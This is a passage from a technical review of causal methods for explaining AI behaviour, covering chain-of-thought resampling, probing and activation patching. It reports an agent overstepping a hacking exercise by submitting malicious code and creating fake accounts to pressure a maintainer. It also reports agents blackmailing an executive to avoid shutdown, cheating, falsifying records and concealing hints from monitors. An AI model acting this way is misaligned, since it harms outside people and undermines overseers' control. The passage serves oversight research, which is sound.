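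When a small looped model was instructed to conceal the hint, doubling the number of passes from four to eight cut its score on logic puzzles from 77.9% to 41.8%. Scores also fell on science and engineering questions but did not fall consistently on the other five tasks, and looped models as a group were no less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth. Wang and colleagues kept only questions with a positive effect at all three numbers of passes they tried. This filter removes most questions with no effect (only about 5% would remain under the coin-flip assumption above), but four runs give a very poor estimate of the size of each effect.

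The hint in these puzzles was the correct answer. Some of the reasoning suggests that with more passes, the model used the hint only to check an answer it had already worked out. If so, the hint may not have changed the answer, and part of the fall in the score would reflect a change in how the model used hints rather than greater secrecy.

### Did Mythos 5 attack because it took its targets for simulations?

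The same comparison works for agents, with an action in place of the target answer. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise: to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

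AISI's researchers then replayed the incident in simulated copies of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often concluded in its reasoning, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. A monitor that took this reasoning at face value would report that the model attacked because it regarded its targets as simulated. If that were the reason, the attacks should become rarer when the prompt makes clear that a target is real.

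AISI reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. This is evidence against the explanation in the model's own reasoning, that the target was simulated, but it isn't conclusive. The researchers controlled only what the prompt said, and the model might still have treated the target as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues asked the model directly whether attacking would harm real people, and it often attacked even in situations where it said that doing so would. An answer to a direct question doesn't necessarily reflect what drives the model's behaviour during the task, but together the two results make it hard to maintain that the attacks depended on a mistake about who was real.

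The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning includes a statement that the situation is simulated. This seems right, at least until someone shows by intervention that the behaviour stops when the model treats the situation as real.

Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays and also said more often that they were being tested. Comparing them with Mythos 5 can't show whether noticing the test made them behave better, because the models differ in many other ways. To find out, a tester would have to take one of the newer models and vary how obvious the test is.

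### Cheating that spreads between agents

An input can also come from another agent. To test whether agents learn from each other to cheat at their tasks, an experimenter can choose at random which agents see a teammate get away with cheating. An agent's own tendencies then don't affect what it sees.

Suppose 4% of agents cheat when they have seen no cheating, and 80% cheat when they have. By the formula for R, exposure caused at least 95% of the cheating in the exposed group. Because so few agents cheat without exposure, this is strong evidence about individual cases as well as the average. If agents often cheated anyway, the same experiment would provide much weaker evidence about any one case.

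Watching a network of agents would be easier, but the same formula isn't valid there, because the comparison groups agents by how their neighbours turned out to behave. Suppose that 40% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheat, compared with 2% of the others. The formula would again give 95%, but neighbours may cheat together because they face the same temptation. Influence also runs in both directions. If one agent starts cheating by itself and its neighbour copies it, both count as cheaters with a cheating neighbour, although only one was influenced.

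To measure how cheating spreads through a network, an experimenter could choose some agents at random, make them cheat, and make a similar group behave honestly. Comparing the two groups' neighbours, leaving out the planted agents, would give the average causal effect of having a neighbour who cheats. The experimenter would have to treat each network as a single unit when calculating the margin of error, because cheating can spread from one agent to another, so results from connected agents aren't independent.

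## Finding which written reasoning steps matter

AISI could test Mythos 5's stated reason for its attacks by changing the prompt, but prompts often contain nothing suitable to change. For example, an AI agent that is about to be shut down may write "My primary goal is survival" and then blackmail the executive in charge. The overseer wants to know whether that sentence influenced the decision. If it didn't, training the agent to stop writing such sentences would make its reasoning look better without making blackmail less likely.

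### Deleting, masking or resampling a sentence

The simplest test is to delete a reasoning step and see whether the answer changes. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports deleting single steps while leaving the rest of the chain of thought in place. This revealed little because the correct answer was overdetermined, meaning the model could recover it from the other steps.

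A more sensitive version measures how far the probability of the original answer falls. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu, 2026) replaced parts of the reasoning on school maths problems with a placeholder. Chains of calculations were 11 times as common among the critical parts as among the unimportant ones, while phrases that set up an equation were rarer. But replacing a plan leaves the calculation it led to in the text, so the test captures little of the plan's influence.

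A tester with access to the model's internals can instead mask attention, the mechanism through which a language model reads earlier tokens. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. This is meant to isolate direct dependence between sentences, but it makes the model process text with one sentence hidden, which is unlike its normal operation.

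Their main method lets the model write the rest again. To test a sentence $S_i$, the tester does the following:

1. Keep the text up to and including $S_i$, and let the model finish 100 times. Each continuation is called a rollout.
2. Cut the text just before $S_i$ and let the model finish another 100 times. It now writes some sentence $T_i$ in that place.
3. Discard the rollouts from step 2 in which $T_i$ means much the same as $S_i$.
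4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

The result is the sentence's counterfactual importance:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\bigr].$$

Here $A_{S_i}$ is the final answer with the sentence in place, $A'_{S_i}$ is the answer after resampling, $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from", and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of answers. Because the text before the sentence is identical in both sets and the sampler picks $T_i$ at random, the comparison is in effect a randomised experiment. It measures the sentence's total effect, including everything the sentence leads the model to write later.

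Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to 20 attempts at hard maths problems by a 14-billion-parameter model. Sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty mattered more than calculations did. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Its reasoning was leading to the wrong answer, 20, until its thirteenth sentence started a conversion to decimal. The share of rollouts that reached the right answer, 19, then rose sharply. An older test, which makes the model answer immediately after each sentence, misses the importance of the thirteenth sentence because the model hasn't yet done the calculation when it has to answer.

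These findings don't really conflict with those of Khandoga and colleagues. The answer depends on the calculation, and the model does the calculation because of the plan. An overseer who wants to know what steered the model needs the total effect, so resampling is the better choice. Attention masking results correlated only weakly with resampling results (0.20 on average).

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, object that KL divergence doesn't show whether a sentence moved the model towards its final answer or away from it. They instead use the signed change in the probability of that answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar-sounding sentences about a possible mistake. One raised the probability from about 52% to 94%, and the other had no effect. Only about 2% of one small model's steps changed the probability by more than ten percentage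 points, and language models that read the reasoning were poor at identifying those steps.

### Did the stated motive lead to blackmail?

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used resampling to study a blackmail scenario that Anthropic researchers had designed. In the scenario, an AI agent reads a company's email and learns that it will be wiped at 5 p.m. and that the executive responsible is having an affair. For each of four open reasoning models, the study took 20 traces (written chains of thought) that led to blackmail and generated 100 rollouts for every sentence. Another language model sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

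At first, importance looked fairly even across types of sentence because removed ideas could reappear later in the reasoning. If the tester removes a sentence about using the affair as leverage, the model may write much the same thing a few sentences later. Both sets of rollouts then contain the idea, so comparing them shows little difference.

Macar and colleagues call an idea's tendency to come back its resilience. To measure it, they resample the text from the sentence expressing the idea onwards, then look for the closest matching sentence in the new text. If the match is close enough, they resample again from there. The resilience score is the number of rounds the idea survives. Statements about self-preservation had the lowest scores in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds.

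They then recalculated importance using only the rollouts in which the content never came back:

$$\text{importance}{+}{+}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\;\big\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\bigr].$$

Self-preservation sentences scored about 0.001 to 0.003. If a model blackmails half the time with such a sentence in place, a score in this range means that removing the sentence would change the rate by two to four percentage points. Two sets of 100 runs with the same 50% rate would show an average divergence of about 0.01 by chance, so scores this low are no evidence of any effect. Sentences containing a plan, such as emailing the executive a threat to expose the affair, scored higher.

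The higher score for plans is less convincing than the low score for self-preservation, because the filter selects rollouts by what the model wrote after the intervention. For example, a model might blackmail in 80 of 100 runs whether or not the tester removes a certain plan sentence, and always write out the plan before blackmailing. Discarding the runs in which the plan comes back would leave only the 20 without blackmail, so the sentence would look decisive even though it may only record a decision the model had already made. The same selection would tend to raise the score for self-preservation too, but that score was still close to zero.

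The result concerns the sentences the model writes and doesn't establish its motives. Macar and colleagues describe it as a null finding and acknowledge that a model's internal processing may differ from what it writes. The threat of shutdown could still drive the blackmail even if the model doesn't mention it. Testing this would require removing the threat from the emails and comparing the rates of blackmail.

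### Realistic and artificial edits

Researchers have often tested a model's reasoning by inserting sentences they wrote themselves. Macar and colleagues compared this with more realistic edits. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail or whistleblowing, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some were handwritten, and others came from other models or from the same model's other traces. For the realistic edits, they resampled the model at the point of insertion and kept the sentences that had the intended meaning.

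The first three kinds had small and inconsistent effects. The resampled sentences had larger effects and sometimes eliminated the behaviour. One reason is that artificial sentences often don't fit. After a sentence about the executive's passcode, the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" had no effect, and the model went on discussing his keycard. In another trace, the model itself wrote "However, that's speculative" about a scheme to get the passcode, and then considered writing to the board instead.

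In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of handwritten sentences had no effect on the text immediately after them, compared with 11.4% of resampled ones. But both kinds changed the model's immediate plan about two-thirds of the time, so the difference must come mostly from whether the change lasted and whether it led away from blackmail.

The models more likely ignored the artificial sentences through ordinary error correction than because they noticed the tampering. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four open models that someone might have edited their reasoning, but the models still detected edits only slightly more often than chance. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the reasoning of nine models in seven ways, including adding wrong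 steps and invented facts. The models usually still reached the right answer, often after expressing doubt with phrases such as "wait".

Paraphrasing kept the content of the reasoning but was more harmful because it removed many of these expressions of doubt. An artificial edit can therefore have too little effect because the model corrects it, or have an effect unrelated to the reason the tester wanted to test.

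This is a good argument for using alternatives that the model might well have written itself. It also fits Lewis's idea that the hypothetical world should differ from the actual one as little as possible. But resampling can't test an alternative that the model never produces. If all 100 rollouts repeat the same idea, the tester has nothing to compare it with and needs an artificial edit. Realistic edits aren't always more effective, either. On maths problems, 32% of resampled sentences had no immediate effect, compared with 9% of handwritten ones, perhaps because a mathematical correction depends less on context.

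### Transplanting reasoning from a hinted prompt

When a hint changes the answer but the reasoning never mentions it, there is no sentence about the hint for a tester to remove. Macar and colleagues took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" made a wrong answer at least ten percentage points more common. For each question, they chose a reasoning trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, along with the first sentence of the trace, then the first two, and so on. The model completed the reasoning 100 times from each of these starting points.

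As the transplanted text got longer, the hinted answer became more common, usually through a gradual rise rather than a jump at any one sentence. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had the hint. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint slightly shifts many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. A monitor that looks for one false statement may therefore find nothing.

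Some of the rise would presumably occur without a hint, since the model should become more likely to answer B as it sees more of any trace that ends in B. To isolate the hint's contribution, a tester could transplant unhinted traces that reached the same answer and compare the two curves.

Resampling finds important steps in far fewer responses when the hint stays in the prompt. When Du and colleagues added a suggested answer to moral questions, only 15% of responses contained a step that clearly changed the outcome, compared with 58% without the suggestion. This is because, with the suggestion present, the model would mostly reach the same answer whatever it wrote. Transplanting can still show what influence the text has by itself.

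### Attribution within a single trace

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoid resampling altogether. Their method, AttriCoT, keeps the trace fixed, removes one part of the prompt or reasoning at a time, and measures how probable each later step still is. It then fits a linear causal model to the results:

$$\log P(y_t) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_s \alpha_{s,t}\,\mathbb{I}(x_s) + \sum_{\tau<t} \beta_{\tau,t}\,\mathbb{I}(y_\tau).$$

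The left side is the average log-probability of the tokens in step $y_t$, given the text that remains. Each $x_s$ is a part of the prompt, each $y_\tau$ is an earlier step, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if that part or step is present and 0 if the tester has removed it. The coefficient $\beta_{\tau,t}$ is the importance of step τ for step t, and $\gamma_t$ is a constant.

In the default version, the causal model adds little to the masking. If the tester removes only one part at a time and leaves out an optional penalty on large coefficients, each fitted coefficient equals the drop in log-probability when that part is missing. A version that also removes random pairs did only slightly better.

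Wei and colleagues evaluated the rankings by removing the top-ranked parts and measuring how much the probability of the later step fell. AttriCoT beat the masking method from *Thought Anchors* in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. On school maths problems, it scored 3% to 19% higher than the better version of that method. However, this test favours methods that predict the effects of removals, which is what AttriCoT measures. The test doesn't establish that the top-ranked steps are the ones that steered the model.

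In the blackmail example, if a tester removes "My primary goal is survival" but leaves the plan in place, the threatening email will probably remain likely because the plan calls for it. A low score for the sentence would therefore not show that the model would have blackmailed anyone without it. To test that, the tester would have to resample the reasoning so that the model could take another course.

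AttriCoT is better suited to explaining one piece of text that a user has seen, such as by showing which earlier steps or parts of the prompt a conclusion relies on. It can still miss steps that matter when a conclusion is overdetermined, for example when two earlier sentences state the same intermediate result. A linear model can't represent this redundancy, even with data on pairs of steps.

### Cost and the similarity threshold

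AttriCoT's main advantage is that it takes less compute than resampling. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Resampling every sentence in a trace of that length 100 times takes about 14,400 rollouts, or roughly 30 million tokens. AttriCoT would need only about 150 passes over the existing text and wouldn't generate any new text.

Testers can reduce the compute that resampling requires. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) finds that models typically settle on an answer well before they stop reasoning, often in a single step, and that later steps leave that answer's probability unchanged. A tester could skip those later steps. Testers can also pool similar sentences from many traces. Macar and colleagues did this for a model that screened job applicants, resampling only once from each sentence. "Therefore, the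 answer is no" went with a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the decision. Reminders that the question was only whether to interview the candidate had more effect, and for one résumé raised the acceptance rate by 7.5 percentage points.

Resampling also requires testers to make the model continue from a partly written chain of thought. Napa and colleagues note that the interfaces of proprietary frontier models don't allow this, so outside testers would need the developer to run the test or give them special access.

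The results also depend on what counts as the same idea. Both resampling studies convert sentences into vectors and treat two sentences as different if their similarity is below the median in the data, which was 0.8 in *Thought Anchors*. If the threshold is too high, rewordings count as different, so the idea stays in the comparison runs and its importance looks too small. If it is too low, few rollouts remain for comparison, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates from fewer than about ten are unreliable. A tester should repeat the analysis at several thresholds and report how many rollouts remain at each.

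Du and colleagues avoid the threshold by keeping every rollout, including those in which the model writes the same thing again. Under their measure, a step the model would always write scores zero, even if the answer logically depends on it. The measure is reasonable for finding where a run could have gone differently, but a zero doesn't mean the model could have reached its answer without the step.

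## Finding which internal parts of a model matter

When a model follows a hint but leaves it out of its written reasoning, an overseer with the model's weights can look for the hint's influence in the activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output. Probing shows that the activations contain information about something, such as whether a statement is true. The model may not use that information, though people often treat a successful probe as evidence that it does. Activation patching shows that changing some of the activations changes the output.

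### Information that the model doesn't use

A probe is a small, usually linear classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. To build a probe for truth, a researcher runs the model on statements labelled true or false, records the activations h at one layer, and fits weights w so that the weighted sum w·h is high for true statements and low for false ones. If the probe beats guessing on new statements, the activations and the statements' truth have positive mutual information. A probe can also score well by memorising words, so researchers check how well it learns random labels for the same words, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains.

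Activations can carry information about a behavior without helping to cause it. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested whether a probe could detect when an AI agent had falsified something. On runs by Google's Gemini, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.979, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the activations came from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which had only replayed the records of the runs, so they can't have caused anything Gemini did. The probe may still be useful as a detector, although it caught only 56.8% of the runs with falsification at a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% at one that wrongly flagged 1%.

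Finding out whether a model uses some information requires an intervention. An early method is amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. They used a linear probe to find the direction d in which the activations encode a property, and then deleted that direction:

$$h' = h - (d \cdot h)\,d,$$

where d has length 1. The resulting drop in the model's performance measures how much the model relied on the property. According to Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, amnesic probing showed that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the property matters for the task.

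*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied models trained on sequences of nested brackets, in which the correct closing bracket depends only on the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes could read this bracket from the activations, along with the depth of the nesting and the distance between brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. Deleting the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but performance collapsed when the model's attention to the most recent open bracket was blocked.

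Results are less clear for truth probes in larger models. Tiwari and colleagues told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions wrongly and studied a probe for truth in its activations. They split the activations into 16,384 components, called features, and ranked these by their weight in the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked high only in the probe ranking and 1% for 16 random features.

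When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the first two figures were 12.2% and 8.5%. The features that only the probe favours therefore have some effect, but less than you would expect from their weights. Removing the shared features also didn't make the model honest. Of 800 answers, 86 changed from "true" to "false" and 4 changed the other way, and accuracy did not rise above its initial 40%.

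A failed probe is also weak evidence that a component doesn't matter. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the activations at the objects' positions affected the model's answer, although a linear probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could read the count easily, but changing the activations had no effect.

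Some researchers follow up a successful probe by steering, which means pushing the activations in a chosen direction. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) found that activations recorded before an agent's decision predicted whether it would deceive, and that steering made it honest more often. But steering is an imprecise intervention. The strongest push also produced more invalid outputs, and the paper acknowledges that it did not isolate the mechanism. Failed steering is also inconclusive, because the best direction for predicting a behaviour can differ from the best one for changing it (*Position*, 2026). A probe may therefore be a good detector even if steering along its direction does nothing.

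### Activation patching

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains activation patching with a grammar test. After "The manager", a model should prefer "is" to "are". To find out whether some component contributes to this, a researcher does the following:

1. Run the model on "The managers" and save the component's activation.
2. Run it on "The manager" and record the margin, which is the score of "is" minus the score of "are".
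3. Run it on "The manager" again, but put in the saved activation and let the later layers recompute.
4. Take the change in the margin as the component's effect.

This is the same kind of nested counterfactual as in the panda example, but in a network a researcher can compute it exactly. The result for one prompt is counterfactual dependence, and averaging over many prompts gives an average causal effect.

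Patching can go in two directions. Noising, described in the steps above, removes the component's normal contribution. Denoising starts from the other prompt and restores the component's normal activation.

The direction matters when components are redundant. An attention head is one of the units a layer uses to read earlier tokens. Suppose either of two heads, A and B, can supply the answer on its own. The margin is 2 when the model has the answer and 0 when it doesn't. The table shows how much each patch changes the margin.

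| How the heads work together | Remove A only, or B only | Restore A only, or B only | Remove B after removing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are active, and either is enough | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2 |
| A is enough, and B becomes active only if A fails | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | 2 |
| The answer needs both | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The top row shows the OR circuit again. Removing either head alone changes nothing, but removing both eliminates the answer. A researcher who removed one head at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Mueller argues that this error is likely in neural networks because many neurons in a layer have similar effects. The error may also be systematic. If a model stores some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single patches will consistently miss those kinds.

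Mueller recommends patching in both directions, using more varied prompts and searching over sets of components. Testing every set is impossible in a large model, so the search has to be greedy, adding one component at a time. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that noising finds all the parts of an "and" but not of an "or", and that the reverse holds for denoising. They ran both methods on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads that researchers often use for such work. The "or" connections they found came almost entirely from components with the same function, while the "and" connections usually came from components with different functions.

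Using both directions still misses head B in the middle row. B was inactive in the normal run, so restoring its normal activation has no effect. B can be found only by removing A first.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, express the gap between the two directions as an interaction:

$$\text{noising effect} = \text{denoising effect} + \text{interaction}.$$

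For head A in the top two rows, this is 0 = 2 − 2. A negative interaction means the head matters less when the rest of the model works normally, and a positive one means it depends on other components. One head in GPT-2 small had an effect of 2.58 under denoising, the largest of the 144 heads, but only 0.29 under noising. Reporting only one of these figures can be badly misleading.

### Measured self-repair

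Researchers first documented backups of this kind in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Three attention heads, known as name movers, are largely responsible for the model writing the right name. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) then showed that when a whole attention layer was removed from a language model, another layer compensated. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributed 39% of the self-repair in the name task to two heads that normally lower the right name's score, and lower it less when the name movers are removed.

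In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair on ordinary text by comparing how much a head directly adds to the score of the correct next token with how much the score falls when they remove the head. If a head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, other parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair in many later layers of several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

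Possibly 30% of the repair came from normalisation, a step that rescales the activations to a standard size. Removing one contribution makes the total smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. Self-repair therefore doesn't always involve a dedicated backup.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), removing all three name movers in the name task lowered the margin between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

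They address this by measuring each remaining head's effect twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and ranking heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues compared the growth with directly measured repair in twelve other tests, the correlation was positive in eleven but averaged only 0.12. The method also requires knowing the main heads in advance.

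Besides backing each other up, components can reverse their effect when others are patched. On the same task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the 26 heads of the known circuit, and the margin fell by 4.75. When they patched all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help while the circuit is intact but push towards the wrong name once it is patched.

### Choosing the replacement value

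Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. This may be because they replaced activations with ones from another prompt, whereas the original study replaced them with averages. Researchers also use zeros or activations from unrelated text as replacements.

An average may be a value that the model never produces. Mueller cites Neel Nanda's example of two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, a value the later layers have never received. Replacing activations with zero can cause a similar problem. Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in a small model, on the tokens where it contributed most. The rescaling step amplified the other contributions on 91% of these tokens when the replacement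 came from unrelated text, on 99% when it was an average, and on all of them when it was zero. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the score of the correct token even though the head had been adding to it.

Using activations from a closely matched prompt avoids most of this, but it tests only the difference between the two prompts. If the replacement prompt for the name task swaps the two names, both prompts contain a repeated name, so patching can't reveal the heads that detect the repetition. All four heads in one such group then drop out of the top 26, including one that ranks second when the replacement prompt has three different names.

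The same would apply to hints. If a hint points to answer B, replacing a component's activations with those from a prompt without a hint tests everything the hint does through that component. Using activations from a prompt that hints at C instead leaves out the effect of whatever the two hints share, such as the fact that the user has an opinion.

### Why dependence doesn't chain

Researchers often link the components they find into a diagram called a circuit, and it is tempting to read influence along its arrows. Mueller's second argument is that this can be a mistake. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking. But the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved, so the survival doesn't depend on the boulder. (Lewis's rule about chains would count the boulder as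 a cause of the survival.)

Similarly, one neuron may strongly affect a second, which strongly affects the output, yet have little effect on the output because it also triggers something that cancels the second neuron's effect. A component is sure to affect the output through a second component that affects it if every path from the first to the output runs through the second and the first can put the second into any of its possible states. Mueller thinks such bottlenecks are unlikely at the level of single neurons or heads.

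Tracing a circuit by keeping only the components that change the output can therefore leave out how the model arrived at an intermediate result. For example, an earlier study of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, found a feature that helps continue numbered lists, but nothing that led to it. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's own activation as the outcome instead of the model's output, and found a chain from features that detect particular numbers, through features that detect sequences of numbers, to features that detect increasing sequences.

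Mueller advises keeping some of these locally important components and treating each arrow as a claim about its two ends only. To find out whether a component affects the final answer, an overseer should patch that component and measure the answer directly. Keeping every local link would make the diagram unreadable, so Mueller suggests using varied data to filter out components that matter only for a few unusual inputs.

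### Learned directions that create effects

A concept rarely occupies a whole head or layer, so researchers also patch single directions within an activation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction until patching it makes the model give the other prompt's answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?* that this training can create effects that the network does not produce on its own.

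Take an activation that consists of two numbers. Switching prompts raises the first number by 1 and leaves the second alone, but the output depends only on the second. Copying the whole activation from the other prompt therefore has no effect. Now patch only the diagonal direction, d = (1, 1)/√2. This copies the part of the change Δ = (1, 0) that lies along d:

$$(d \cdot \Delta)\,d = (0.5,\ 0.5).$$

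The patch raises the second number by 0.5, which changes the output, even though switching prompts never changes that number. The patch leaves out the rest of the change, (0.5, −0.5), which would have cancelled this effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder changes the output in the opposite direction.

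They measured this in fourteen models. Copying the entire last activation before the output has exactly the same effect as switching the prompt. DAS with its usual training objective typically had 1.6 to 3 times that effect, depending on the model. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of switching the prompt, its effect was typically within 3% of that target.

In the six smallest models, DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 places. In one example, a model judged a film review, and the patch was at the verb "cherished" in layer 10. Copying the whole activation had 9% of the effect of switching the review, while patching only the direction DAS learned had 86%. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output, usually by a small amount, although copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even in combination with one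 other part of the sentence.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of the whole activation next to that of any learned direction. If the learned direction has a larger effect, the excess should not count as stronger evidence about the network. If only the learned direction has an effect, that effect is not evidence that the network uses that place. The check can also miss places the network does use, because backups in several other places could hide the effect of a whole activation.

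Makelov and colleagues called such effects illusions in 2024, while Wu and colleagues replied that they may reveal causal structure that the network has but doesn't normally use. If an overseer only wants to know whether a harmful behaviour can be stopped by intervening at a particular place in the model, a learned direction that stops it there is enough. The model's usual route to the behaviour might still be intact, though nobody seems to have tested this for edits made for safety.

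### Causal abstraction

Even a sound patching result shows only that a component affects the output, not what the component does. Causal abstraction sets a stricter standard. The researcher writes down an algorithm, matches each of its variables to a part of the network, and checks whether patching those parts has the effect the algorithm predicts.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, illustrate this with a task about two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm is to check the first pair, check the second pair, and then check whether the two results agree. Suppose a researcher thinks that certain neurons store the result for the first pair. On an input where only the first pair matches, the answer is "false". The researcher then copies the activations of these neurons from other inputs:

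| Input that supplies the activations | Its own answer | Algorithm's prediction after the copy | Result if the neurons really store the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither pair matches | True | True | True |
| Only the second pair matches | False | True | False |

The first copy changes the output as the algorithm predicts, but it would do the same if the neurons stored the final answer. Only the second copy can be used to distinguish the two possibilities. Geiger and colleagues call such copies interchange interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions that give the predicted output, which is 100% if the algorithm fits perfectly.

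The score still depends on how freely the researcher may match variables to parts of the network. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that the standard becomes meaningless if the matching can be any function. Restricting the match to a simple direction doesn't fully solve this. DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole activation at 16,489 places, and at 8,800 of them it also scored significantly higher on accuracy. Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest also requiring that the network itself produce the effect at that place, but nobody has yet worked out which published findings would pass.

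## Using gradients in place of interventions

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component and every prompt. That is manageable for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small but not for the individual neurons of a large model. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion places to patch in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens.

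Gradients take far less computation than interventions. After an ordinary run, one backward pass (the calculation developers use to train the model) gives the derivative of the output with respect to every internal activation at once. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, uses these derivatives to estimate the results of patching.

### A straight-line estimate

Let a be a component's activation on one prompt, and let δ be the change that would turn it into the activation from another prompt. M(a) is the score of interest, such as the margin between the right and wrong names, as a function of this one activation. Patching measures M(a+δ) − M(a). A Taylor expansion splits that difference into terms of increasing order:

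$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta + \dots$$

Here ∇M is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta.$$

One run on each prompt gives δ for all the components, and one backward pass gives all the gradients.

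The estimate is exact when M is linear between the two activations, but it can be badly wrong when M flattens out. For example, y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. Moving x from 0 to 2 raises y by 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the estimated effect of moving x back to 0 is 0. At x = 0 the gradient is 1, so the estimated effect of moving x to 2 is 2, twice the true figure. The same component can therefore look irrelevant or twice as important as it is, depending on which run the gradient comes from.

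Integrated gradients, a method that Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan published in 2017, deals with this by averaging the gradient along the whole path from a baseline x′ to x:

$$\mathrm{IG} = (x-x')\int_0^1 f'\bigl(x'+t(x-x')\bigr)\,dt.$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path to x = 2 and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct answer, 1. The method needs a baseline because it accounts for the difference between two outputs. A baseline of 0.5 would give 0.5, and a baseline of 1 would give 0. In patching, the other prompt provides the baseline.

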